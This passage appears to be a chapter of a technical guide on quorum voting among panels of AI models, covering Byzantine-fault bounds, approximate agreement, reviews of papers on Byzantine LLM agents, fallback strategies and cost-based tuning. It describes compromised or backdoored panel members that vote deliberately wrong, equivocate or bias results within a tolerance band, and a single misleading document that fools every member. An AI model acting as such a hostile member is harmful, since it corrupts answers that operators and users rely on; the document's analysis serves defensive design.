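The shared errors in the last section were accidents, but a panel member can also return deliberately wrong answers, for example because an attacker controls the server that runs it or has hidden a backdoor in its weights. Engineers call such a member Byzantine. It may return any output, including one chosen to mislead, or return nothing. Let f be the largest number of Byzantine members the operator wants to withstand. The remaining members are honest, which means only that they follow the procedure and return their own answers, which may still be wrong.

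### The quorum needed against f Byzantine members

When a trusted coordinator receives every answer directly, each Byzantine member has exactly one vote. Three conditions then follow from counting.

- **k ≥ f + 1:** every agreeing group contains an honest member, because at most f of its members are Byzantine. Under the all-pairs rule, the emitted value is within ε of that honest member's answer.
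- **k ≥ 2f + 1:** honest members outnumber Byzantine ones in every agreeing group, and the group's median lies within the range of the honest members' answers.
- **n ≥ k + f:** the coordinator can still find a quorum if f members stay silent, because n − f answers arrive.

The second condition relies on the same argument as the earlier bound for accurate members. When more than half of a group's answers lie within a range, the group's median does too. The median could be above every honest answer only if at least f + 1 members were Byzantine.

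| Byzantine members (f) | Quorum that guarantees one honest member | Panel needed | Quorum that keeps the median in the honest range | Panel needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

These panel sizes assume that all honest members agree within ε. To tolerate one honest member timing out or giving a different answer, the panel needs one more member.

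The number f is a count of compromised members rather than break-ins. If three models on a panel of five reach the coordinator through the same company's gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway controls all three. The operator would have to plan for f = 3, which requires at least seven members.

For labels, a quorum of f + 1 already ensures that at least one honest member gave the emitted answer, since everyone in the group gave the same one. That is weak protection if the honest member is wrong. Suppose f = 1 and k = 2, and the two honest members return 41.4, which is right, and 57.0, which is wrong. If a Byzantine member also returns 57.0, the system emits the wrong answer instead of abstaining. The Byzantine member cannot see the other answers, but an attacker who can put the same question to the same public models can often predict them. With a quorum of 2f + 1, a wrong answer is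 emitted only if at least f + 1 honest members give it.

### A dishonest answer inside the tolerance band

A Byzantine member can pull the result in one direction while staying inside the tolerance band. Suppose ε = 1 and k = 3, and two honest members return 40.0 and 40.2. A third, dishonest member can return anything from 39.2 to 41.0 and still agree with both. It can move the midpoint between 39.7 and 40.5, and the mean between 39.8 and 40.4. It can move the median only between the two honest answers, 40.0 and 40.2.

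The dishonest member has more influence over the result when the honest members disagree slightly. Suppose a fourth member, also honest, returns 41.1. The three honest answers now span 1.1, so they do not form a quorum of three. If the dishonest member returns 39.2, the coordinator finds the group 39.2, 40.0 and 40.2 and emits the median, 40.0. If it returns 41.2, the group is 40.2, 41.1 and 41.2, and the coordinator emits 41.1. Both results lie within the honest range, as the guarantee requires, but the dishonest member has chosen between them. That choice could decide the outcome if someone later applies a threshold to the number.

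A single shift of this kind looks like ordinary noise. An operator may be able to detect repeated shifts by checking, over many questions, whether one member's answers are usually on the same side of the panel's median.

### Why members need more numbers without a coordinator

In systems without a coordinator, the members have to settle on a result by exchanging messages. A Byzantine member can equivocate, that is, tell different members different things. Suppose A and B are honest, C is Byzantine, and each member accepts a value once two of the three support it. A supports 10 and B supports 50. C tells A that it supports 10 and tells B that it supports 50, so A accepts 10 and B accepts 50. Requiring all three to agree would prevent this, but C could then block every decision by staying silent.

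A fourth member solves the problem. With a quorum of three out of four, any two quorums share at least two members. At least one of those is honest, and an honest member supports only one value. In general, two quorums of size k share at least 2k − n members, and this overlap must be larger than f to guarantee an honest member. The quorum also cannot be larger than n − f, or silent members could block it. Putting k = n − f into 2k − n > f gives n > 3f, so the group needs at least 3f + 1 members. Signed messages and firm deadlines can lower this number, because members can then forward what they received and expose anyone who signed two values.

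Patel and colleagues trace the bound of 3f + 1 to work by Lamport and colleagues in 1982, but say that 2f + 1 agents are enough for their own system because model errors resemble crashes. The comparison is poor because a crashed machine returns nothing, while a mistaken model votes for a wrong answer. A panel of 2f + 1 can still outvote f wrong members in their design, but this is because a trusted coordinator counts the votes and no member can equivocate.

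### Approximate agreement

When the values are numbers, members can aim to finish close together instead of exactly equal. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gave a method with two guarantees:

- **Agreement:** the honest members finish with values within ε of one another.
- **Validity:** each honest member's final value lies within the range of the values that the honest members started with.

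The method needs n ≥ 3f + 1 and a deadline for messages. In each round, every member does the following.

1. It sends its current value to all members, including itself.
2. It collects n values and fills in a default for any that are missing.
3. It discards the f lowest and the f highest.
4. From the rest, it takes the lowest value and every f-th value after that, and adopts their average as its new value.

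Step 3 protects validity because at most f of the collected values come from dishonest members, so any values outside the range of the honest members' values are among those discarded. Suppose A, B and C are honest and start with 10, 30 and 50, a spread of 40. D is Byzantine and sends 100 to A, 0 to B and 30 to C. With f = 1, the first round goes as follows.

| Member | Values received | Values kept | New value |
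|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30, 50, 100 | 30, 50 | 40 |
| B | 0, 10, 30, 50 | 10, 30 | 20 |
| C | 10, 30, 30, 50 | 30, 30 | 30 |

The honest values now span 20 instead of 40. In general, each round divides their spread by at least

c = ⌊(n − 2f − 1) / f⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For four members with one Byzantine, c is 2. The number of rounds needed is log_c(spread / ε), rounded up. To bring a spread of 40 down to 1, log₂ 40 is about 5.3, so the members need six rounds. In the worst case, the spread falls to 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625. With seven members and one Byzantine, c is 5 and three rounds are enough. Dolev and colleagues prove that no averaging rule of this general kind can guarantee a larger reduction in a single round.

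Members calculate the number of rounds from the values they receive in the first round, including the dishonest ones. If D begins by sending 1,000,000, the others plan for 20 rounds instead of six. The extra rounds waste time but cannot move the result outside the honest range. A limit on which values count as plausible would reduce the delay.

Without deadlines, a member cannot distinguish a slow member from one that has failed. No method can then guarantee that the members reach exact agreement in finite time, even if only one of them may fail. Approximate agreement is still possible, but the algorithm by Dolev and colleagues needs n ≥ 5f + 1.

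This method has a serious drawback for a panel of AI models, because it produces agreement even when the members disagreed at the start. If three members start with values of 10, 30 and 50, at least two of them are probably badly wrong. A quorum with a tolerance of 1 would abstain, but six rounds of averaging bring the values to less than 1 apart. An operator who uses approximate agreement therefore needs to test the starting values for a quorum before averaging them.

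### Experiments with agents that negotiate

The averaging rounds are plain arithmetic, so each model needs to answer only once and ordinary software can do the rest. Berdoz and colleagues instead left the whole negotiation to language models. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposed a number, gave a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run counted as a valid consensus only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

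In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, the groups reached a valid consensus 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The task was easy. If every agent had adopted the lowest number proposed in the first round and then voted to stop, every run without hostile agents would have succeeded almost immediately. The failures show that these models coordinate badly when nobody gives them a rule, which is a reason to put the rule in software.

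Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. A single hostile agent was enough to make the success rate collapse, mostly because groups ran out of time and rarely because they settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule contributed to the timeouts, since with four hostile agents among twelve, a two-thirds vote needs all eight honest agents. The hostile agents could not equivocate, which is the behaviour that makes 3f + 1 members necessary. The test also covered only one hostile strategy and two fairly small models from one family.

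### A comparison of quorums with a geometric median

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) reports that quorum voting does worse than DecentLLMs, a system in which up to nine worker models answer a question and evaluator models score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the evaluators' scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and returns the answer with the highest combined score. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority quorum.

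Jo and Park compared DecentLLMs with systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the other members vote for it if they consider it better than their own. The two quorum results did not come from actual votes. To simplify the test, Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, which with nine workers is the fourth-best under a two-thirds quorum and the fifth-best under a majority. The comparison therefore shows that the top-ranked answer was right more often than the fourth or fifth. A real leader could also have proposed a better answer.

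Every question had a quorum by assumption, so there were no abstentions to score. Nobody counted how many workers gave the same answer, although this would have been simple with multiple-choice questions. The figures of 64 and 50 are not evidence about quorums in which a coordinator looks for matching answers.

A smaller test of the geometric median is more informative. Jo and Park used one question and eight honest evaluators, then added hostile evaluators that gave 100 points to a hostile worker's answer and 0 to every other answer. DecentLLMs chose a right answer with six hostile evaluators but chose the hostile worker's answer with seven. Jo and Park attribute this to the method's theoretical limit, but honest evaluators had a majority of eight to seven, and elsewhere their paper puts the limit for 15 evaluators at seven hostile ones.

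An ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood the attack. The two best correct answers would each have had a median of 66, and the hostile answer 39, based on the scores Jo and Park published. The 2f + 1 guarantee applies here because there were 15 evaluators and f = 7. The geometric median probably failed because it works on all five criteria at once. On a single scale, all eight honest scores lie on the same side of the hostile ones, so they pull the median the same way. In five dimensions they pull in somewhat different directions, so seven identical hostile votes can outweigh them.

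### Filtering out suspect answers

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of discarding extreme values to answers that are not numbers. Text has no highest or lowest value, so each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers between 0 and 1. It then discards up to f of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer after reading the rest. The network needs enough links to stay connected after this filtering.

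They compared the method with the earlier CP-WBFT, which relies on agents' self-reported confidence. The Byzantine agents exploited this by always claiming a confidence of 1.0. On 100 competition problems, with four strong agents, two weak and one hostile, a majority vote of the non-hostile agents was right 78% to 79% of the time after filtering and 38% to 49% with CP-WBFT.

The sharpest contrast came in a test with four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile agents, on problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament. Before the agents communicated, each honest agent answered every problem correctly. After six rounds, the honest agents' accuracy was 93% with filtering and 10% with CP-WBFT.

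A plain quorum would have done better than either. The four honest agents all began with the right answer, so a coordinator with k = 4 would have emitted it every time, and the three hostile agents could never have formed a quorum. This is the f + 1 rule with f = 3 and n = 7. The quorum would also have taken seven model calls per question instead of the 91 that six rounds of scoring and revision require. Communication can help weak agents, as it did in several of the other tests, but it lets hostile agents influence honest ones that were already right.

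The filter works only as well as the agents judge one another's answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. They also tested only one hostile behaviour, in networks of seven and nine agents.

### Honest members can be wrong

The main objection to using Byzantine bounds for AI models is that the bounds depend on the number of honest members, and an honest model can be wrong. In classical systems, the difference between being honest and being correct mostly doesn't matter, because honest machines run the same deterministic program and are assumed to run it correctly. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, give the example of AI agents that review a request to let a service account change a live system. Every agent receives the same request, follows the protocol and signs its vote. The vote works as designed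 and no agent is Byzantine, but the quorum approves a change that breaks a security boundary.

He and Yu add two quantities to the usual count. The first, e, is the largest number of honest members that will back the same wrong answer. The second, u, is the largest number of honest members that will fail to support a right answer because they reject it, abstain, time out or reply in an unusable form. The panel may exceed either limit with a small, stated probability. Each requirement then has its own condition.

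| Requirement | Condition | If honest members are never wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answer reaches the quorum | k > f + e | k > f |
| A right answer can reach the quorum | k ≤ n − f − u | k ≤ n − f |
| Two conflicting answers cannot both reach it | 2k − n > f | 2k − n > f |

The last two conditions in the right-hand column give n > 3f again. The third condition is unnecessary if a trusted coordinator emits only one answer. For seven members with f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, the quorum must be 4 or 5 if there is such a coordinator, and 5 otherwise. If e rises to 4, the first condition requires at least six votes and the second allows at most five, so no quorum works.

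He and Yu also consider treating every mistaken honest member as Byzantine, which is safe but wasteful. With f = 1 and e = 2, this requires ten members, whereas six members can meet their separate conditions if u = 1. Mistaken members do not equivocate, so they add nothing to the third condition.

However, e can equal the panel size. In the jury study's formula, five models that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5 and a shared-misconception rate of 0.9, all give the same wrong answer on 3.5% of questions. If the operator will tolerate wrong emissions on only 1% of questions, e is 5. The quorum would then have to be more than five votes, which a panel of five can't supply even if it has no Byzantine members.

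He and Yu's main definition of e is even stricter. It applies to the worst question in the whole workload, so if all the honest members reliably get even one question wrong, e equals the number of honest members. For any broad set of questions, an operator can probably get a guarantee only about the average.

Measuring correlations between pairs of models is not enough to find e. Suppose two panels each have three models, and each model is wrong half the time. In the first panel, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally likely. In the second, either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely patterns. Every pair of models has uncorrelated errors in both panels, yet all three are wrong together 25% of the time in the first panel and never in the second.

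He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee a right answer unless something limits how often honest members are wrong together. Without such a limit, the same members could cast the same votes when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The rule has to treat both cases alike, so if it ever emits an answer, it can emit a wrong one. To prevent this, the operator needs a limit on shared error or evidence other than the votes, such as a program that checks the answer.

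### One document that misleads every member

An attacker may not need to compromise any model. If every member reads the same misleading document, they may all give the same wrong answer while f is still zero. He and Yu show that a shared error like this sets a floor on the panel's error rate. If an event leads a full quorum to back the same wrong answer, the rate of wrong emissions is at least the probability of that event. Adding members that read the same document does not lower the floor.

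He and Yu's protocol is exposed to this risk because it gives every member an identical package of evidence. It does so for a good reason, since votes based on different evidence may not answer the same question. Giving members different sources would reduce the risk, but it would also cause more honest disagreement, and it would not help much if the sources had all copied the same false claim.

### The coordinator as a single point of failure

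All the guarantees that assume a trusted coordinator fail if the coordinator is compromised. It could change the question, selectively discard answers, or emit a result that no member gave. If the coordinator crashes, it emits nothing, even if every member is working.

Signed votes limit some of this damage. In He and Yu's protocol, each member signs its vote together with identifiers for the request, the evidence and the round. Anyone who holds the signatures can then recount the votes and check that they belong to the same question, so the coordinator cannot invent a quorum. The coordinator can still withhold a result, or leave out votes and claim that no quorum formed.

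Rotating the coordinator's role among the members removes the fixed point of failure but can be slow. Jo and Park simulated the worst case for systems with a leader, in which Byzantine members lead one after another, and the delay grew almost in proportion to their number. DecentLLMs has no leader and took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of Byzantine members. Its evaluators all send their results to the user, who relies on a majority of them agreeing. The user's own program therefore acts as the trusted coordinator, although it only has to count identical replies.

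If the system runs several copies of the coordinator, the copies have to agree on which answers arrived in time, without a coordinator of their own. Otherwise, when an answer arrives close to the deadline, some copies may include it and others may not, and they could reach different results from the same panel. Reaching this agreement when f copies are compromised generally takes 3f + 1 copies. For many uses, a single coordinator is more sensible, provided it is a short, ordinary program that people can inspect and that does not depend on a language model.

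## What the coordinator does when no quorum forms

When no quorum forms, the coordinator can abstain, refer the question to a person, ask the same models again, add models to the panel, let the models discuss, or hand the question to another model. Every option except abstaining raises coverage, and nearly always the false acceptance rate as well. Let r be the share of questions without a quorum, g the share of those that the fallback answers, and q the share of the fallback's answers that are right. Then

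- coverage rises by r × g;
- the false acceptance rate rises by r × g × (1 − q).

Precision falls whenever q is lower than the quorum's precision. It usually is, because the questions that reach a fallback are mostly hard.

### Abstaining or asking a person

Abstaining changes neither coverage nor the false acceptance rate. It suits tasks where a missing answer does little harm, such as collecting labels from a large archive. The coordinator can't rely on the models to abstain, because they seldom decline to answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models that they could decline and that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, and newer ones may do better.

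If the coordinator refers the question to a person who always answers, coverage rises to 100%. With a quorum of three out of four, the jury study's panel left 28.2% of OlympiadBench problems unanswered and gave wrong answers to 8.0%. If a mathematician solved 90% of the unanswered problems, wrong answers would rise to 10.8% of all problems, and precision would rise only from 88.8% to 89.2%. The person's accuracy has to be measured on problems where the panel reached no quorum, since people probably find many of the same problems hard. Showing the person the panel's answers may save time, but it also makes the person more likely to repeat one of the panel's mistakes.

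### Asking the same models again

Suppose one attempt produces a correct quorum with probability 0.40, a wrong one with probability 0.02 and none with probability 0.58. If attempts are independent and the coordinator repeats them until a quorum forms, the share of wrong emissions is

0.02 + 0.58 × 0.02 + 0.58² × 0.02 + … = 0.02 / 0.42 = 4.8%.

Repetition more than doubles the false acceptance rate, from 2% to 4.8% of questions, and takes 2.4 attempts per question on average. Precision stays at 95.2% only if every question has the same probabilities.

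Now suppose half the questions are easy, with a 78% chance of a correct quorum and no chance of a wrong one. The other half are hard, with a 2% chance of a correct quorum and a 4% chance of a wrong one. The averages for a single attempt are still 40% and 2%.

| Attempts allowed | Questions all alike: coverage / wrong | Half easy, half hard: coverage / wrong | Half easy, half hard: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
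| 1 | 42.0% / 2.0% | 42.0% / 2.0% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 66.4% / 3.2% | 53.4% / 3.9% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 80.5% / 3.8% | 57.9% / 5.6% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 93.4% / 4.4% | 63.3% / 8.9% | 86.0% |
| No limit | 100% / 4.8% | 100% / 33.3% | 66.7% |

Easy questions soon reach a quorum and drop out, so nearly all later attempts are on questions where a quorum is more likely to be wrong than right. An operator who measures precision only on first attempts would miss this.

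Mohamadi and colleagues measured a related effect with a single model. They trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. When the model declined to answer, they asked it again, up to 64 times. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% of puzzles, refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong or unusable answers rose from 3% to 7%. About 79% of the answers gained by asking again were right, compared with 96% of first-try answers.

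Retrying is safest when the failure was technical, such as two models timing out. The coordinator then needs to repeat only the missing calls. If the models disagreed, the coordinator needs a fixed limit on attempts, and the operator has to measure the error rate after the final attempt.

### Loosening the rule after a failure

Widening the tolerance after a failure does similar harm, because wrong answers that were too far apart to form a quorum may fit within the wider band. Any group that fits the narrow band also fits the wide one, so the coordinator emits a result on exactly the same questions as if it had used the wide tolerance from the start. In the earlier example of five evenly spread wrong answers and a quorum of three, widening the tolerance from 2% of the range to 10% after a failure raises the overall risk of a false quorum from 1.1% to 21%.

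Starting narrow does have the advantage of giving a tight group priority over a looser, larger one. The same reasoning applies to lowering the quorum after a failure. If the operator wants the extra answers anyway, the coordinator should mark them as a separate tier with its own measured precision, as *VERDICT* does for labels with two votes and labels with three or more.

### Adding models to the panel

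Adding a model brings new evidence, but the new model may also vote for a wrong answer. Suppose two independent models, each right 80% of the time, answer a yes-or-no question. They agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the wrong one 4% of the time. If a third such model settles the remaining 32%, coverage reaches 100% and wrong emissions rise to 10.4%. When the first two models disagree, their votes cancel out, so the result is only as reliable as the third model alone.

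*LLMs as a Jury* tested this kind of fallback. Two open-weight models answered every problem, and the coordinator queried two more only when the first two disagreed.

| Benchmark | Problems needing all four | Calls per problem | Accuracy, two models | Accuracy, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% | 2.07 | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11% | 2.22 | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 3.20 | 40.0% | 70.0% |
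| AIME 2025 | 63% | 3.27 | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| GPQA | 70% | 3.40 | 31.3% | 36.9% |

The fallback matched the accuracy of asking all four models every time. This is not very surprising, because two matching votes out of four can be tied but not outvoted. The method still makes fewer model calls, especially on easy problems.

However, this coordinator never abstains. On GPQA it was wrong on 63.1% of questions, whereas a quorum of three out of four gave a wrong answer on 9.6%. An operator can also save calls while keeping that quorum by having the coordinator ask three models first, stop if all three match or all three differ, and ask the fourth only after a 2–1 split. When answers have to match exactly, this gives the same results as asking all four.

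### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

Instead of fixing the panel size, the coordinator can keep collecting votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Here k is a lead, not a quorum. With two possible answers and independent votes that are each right with probability p, the final answer is right with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

As with a fixed panel, the odds that the winner is right for a given p depend only on its lead, not on the number of rounds. A lead of k votes gives odds of (p / (1 − p))^k to 1.

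The average number of votes is k(2P − 1) / (2p − 1), where P is the probability that the final answer is right. For p = 0.8:

| Lead required | Final answer right | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 8.3 |

A fixed panel would need 11 votes on every question for its majority to be right at least 98.5% of the time. The sequential rule needs fewer on average because it uses few votes on clear questions. When the rule requires a lead of three votes, 52% of questions end after three votes, and about 5% need more than nine.

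The formula uses a separate p for each question. If p is 0.4, the final answer is right 23% of the time with a lead of three and 12% with a lead of five, so requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. The rule also always returns an answer unless the operator sets a maximum number of votes.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it.

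MAKER makes separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The coordinator discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because such responses are more often wrong. It collects the remaining answers, counting only exact matches as agreement, until one leads by three votes. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

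For a task of s steps, the formula for the lead-by-k rule gives a chance of finishing without error of

[1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s).

If one response in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of finishing the task is practically zero without voting, 35% with a required lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

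This is far better evidence than the Six Sigma Agent's calculated rates. A run of 1,048,575 correct steps puts the error rate below about 2.9 per million steps with 95% confidence, at least for this puzzle. However, the task was unusually favourable. The models did not have to find the strategy, every step had one short correct answer that could be matched exactly, and the right move was by far the most likely response. Meyerson and colleagues present the experiment as a test of carrying out a plan and leave planning to later work.

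The calculation also assumes independent errors. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. But that sample covers only 1% of the puzzle, so it could easily miss a few troublesome steps, and the full run did contain some. More steps than expected had two wrong votes at the start, particularly when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step took 18 rounds of voting, which would almost never happen at an error rate of one in 1,000.

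All the votes also came from one model, gpt-4.1-mini. If it had consistently misread a position, the wrong move would have gained a lead of three almost immediately.

### Letting the models discuss

Discussion is an appealing fallback because a model may correct a mistake after reading a better argument. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of ending such discussions. Its main tests used three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. Under the three consensus protocols, the agents talked until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Under the four voting protocols, they talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed solutions.

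| Benchmark | One agent, reasoning step by step | Discussion, then voting | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The scores are percentages, averaged over the protocols in each group, and the voting column leaves out approval voting. Under that protocol, agents could support any number of answers and often supported all of them, so 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

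Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions (the first three rows), by 2.8 points on average, and voting works better for reasoning questions, by 13.2. The 13.2-point lead comes almost entirely from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSR, since the difference on StrategyQA was 0.2 points. Several of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs.

The table doesn't show that discussion itself helps, because it has no column for three agents that vote without talking. Other results in the study suggest that less interaction is better. On StrategyQA, accuracy gradually fell as the agents talked for more rounds before voting, and gradually rose as more agents took part. Having every agent write its own first draft raised accuracy by 3.3%. Letting the agents share only their latest solutions raised it by 7.4%. Without such measures, agents tended to refine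 the first answer instead of proposing their own. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may argue more usefully.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) examines the questions that matter most for a fallback, those on which the models disagreed at first. Agents began with different answers on 1,963 questions, and after three rounds of debate they had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). A coordinator that required unanimity would have abstained on all 469 before the debate and returned a wrong answer to each of them afterwards.

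Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence because the votes are no longer independent. Suppose three independent models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Without discussion, they are unanimous on 52% of questions, and their unanimous answers are right 98.5% of the time. If they discuss the other questions and the dissenting model always switches to the majority's answer, they become unanimous on every question but are right on only 89.6%. The answers that began as 2–1 votes are still right only 80% of the time after they become 3–0 votes. Wrong unanimous answers rise from 0.8% of questions to 10.4%.

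Real debates roughly follow this pattern. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when a 2–1 split became unanimous, the group settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. According to its control tests, most of the change came from agents simply reconsidering their answers or seeing the others' labels, and reading the full arguments added little.

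Agents sometimes improve their answers by changing them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied groups of five GPT-4o agents and found that, when at least one of the others was right, agents were more likely to benefit from adopting another's answer than to be harmed by it. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), by contrast, at least one Ministral-3-8B agent found the right answer to 53.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, but the team's final answer was right on only 20.7%. No coordinator could have reached 53.0%, since it would have had to know which agent was right on each problem, but the size of the gap suggests that the debate did real damage.

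Discussion can therefore raise accuracy while making agreement useless as a test of accuracy. If an operator uses discussion, the coordinator should first look for a quorum among the independent answers and start a discussion only if none forms. It should label any result of that discussion as agreed after discussion, so that nobody mistakes it for an independent quorum.

### Handing the question to another model

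A model outside the panel can help if it fails on different questions. *VERDICT* tested this on the 48 journal images on which no two of its four programs agreed. It gave them to gpt-5.5, a general model, which returned a structure for 27 and was right on 20.

| | Quorum of 2 alone | With gpt-5.5 as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted, out of 263 | 215 | 242 |
| Correct | 191 | 211 |
| Wrong | 24 | 31 |
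| Coverage | 81.7% | 92.0% |
| Precision | 88.8% | 87.2% |

The fallback gained almost three correct structures for each additional wrong one. The panel's own best guesses on the same images were mostly wrong.

The general model, gpt-5.5, was useful only as a fallback. On images where exactly two programs agreed, it was right 50.0% of the time and the panel was right 71.8% of the time. Where three agreed, gpt-5.5 was right 73.1% of the time and the panel 98.7%. Using gpt-5.5 on every image would also have cost about $5.13 in fees, compared with $1.31 for the rejected images alone.

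The share of images that gpt-5.5 resolved is uncertain because there were only 48, and the 95% interval runs from 29% to 56%. In an earlier run on a different set of rejected images, gpt-4o resolved one of 15. An operator therefore has to test the model they plan to use on the questions that the panel rejects, and repeat the test when either changes.

The same approach works for free text if the coordinator can compare meanings. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) describes a system in which several small models answer first and a larger one takes over if their answers differ too much in meaning.

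A chain of fallbacks needs a stopping point. Mohamadi and colleagues trained five versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers and passed each maths problem from the most cautious version to the least, until one of them answered. After four versions, the system had answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% wrongly, and had declined 4.6%. The fifth version, which had no penalty for mistakes, answered nearly all of the rest, adding 1.4 percentage points of correct answers and 3.1 of wrong ones, so more than two thirds of its answers were wrong.

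Handing over more questions does not always help, even when the next model is good. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a chain that consulted weaker models only when the strongest model was uncertain. This chain beat an equally weighted vote. On three types of task, accuracy peaked when the strongest model handed over 20% to 30% of cases and fell when it handed over more. On a fourth, accuracy was highest when it handed over none.

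## Setting the quorum and the tolerance from data

An operator can't work out the best quorum and tolerance from first principles, because they depend on how often these particular models agree on right and wrong answers to these particular questions. The practical course is to measure this:

1. Decide how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, and list the settings to compare.
2. Collect questions like those the system will meet in use, and have people answer them without seeing the models' outputs.
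3. Put each question to every model once and store the raw outputs, including timeouts and refusals.
4. Apply the coordinator's rule to the stored outputs for every pair of k and ε, and count the correct emissions, wrong emissions and abstentions.
5. Choose the pair with the lowest total cost.
6. Freeze that choice and measure it again on fresh questions.

Step 4 requires no new model calls, so testing a hundred pairs takes little more computation than testing one. The margin for counting an emitted number as correct has to stay the same for every ε, or wide tolerances will look better than they are. Questions from the operator's own work are safer than a public benchmark, which the models may have seen in training. Step 6 is necessary because luck usually accounts for part of the best score among many settings.

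### Choosing by cost

If an abstention costs 1 and a wrong answer costs c, the total cost of a setting is the number of abstentions plus c times the number of wrong answers it emits. When a person reviews the abstentions, the unit is the cost of one review. If a review costs £5 and a wrong answer costs £200, c is 40.

The table applies this to invented counts for a panel of five on 1,000 questions.

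| k and ε | Wrong | Abstentions | Coverage | Precision | Cost, c = 5 | Cost, c = 10 | Cost, c = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0.5 | 20 | 280 | 72.0% | 97.2% | 380 | 480 | 1,480 |
| 3 and 1 | 30 | 170 | 83.0% | 96.4% | **320** | 470 | 1,970 |
| 3 and 2 | 60 | 120 | 88.0% | 93.2% | 420 | 720 | 3,720 |
| 4 and 0.5 | 4 | 546 | 45.4% | 99.1% | 566 | 586 | **786** |
| 4 and 1 | 8 | 372 | 62.8% | 98.7% | 412 | **452** | 852 |
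| 4 and 2 | 20 | 300 | 70.0% | 97.1% | 400 | 500 | 1,500 |

As the penalty for wrong answers increases, the best setting first requires one more vote and then a narrower tolerance. The setting k = 4 and ε = 2 is never the best, because k = 3 and ε = 0.5 produces as many wrong answers with fewer abstentions.

For the earlier panel of five independent models, each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the cost per question is:

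- quorum of 3: 0.05792c
- quorum of 4: 0.256 + 0.00672c
- quorum of 5: 0.672 + 0.00032c

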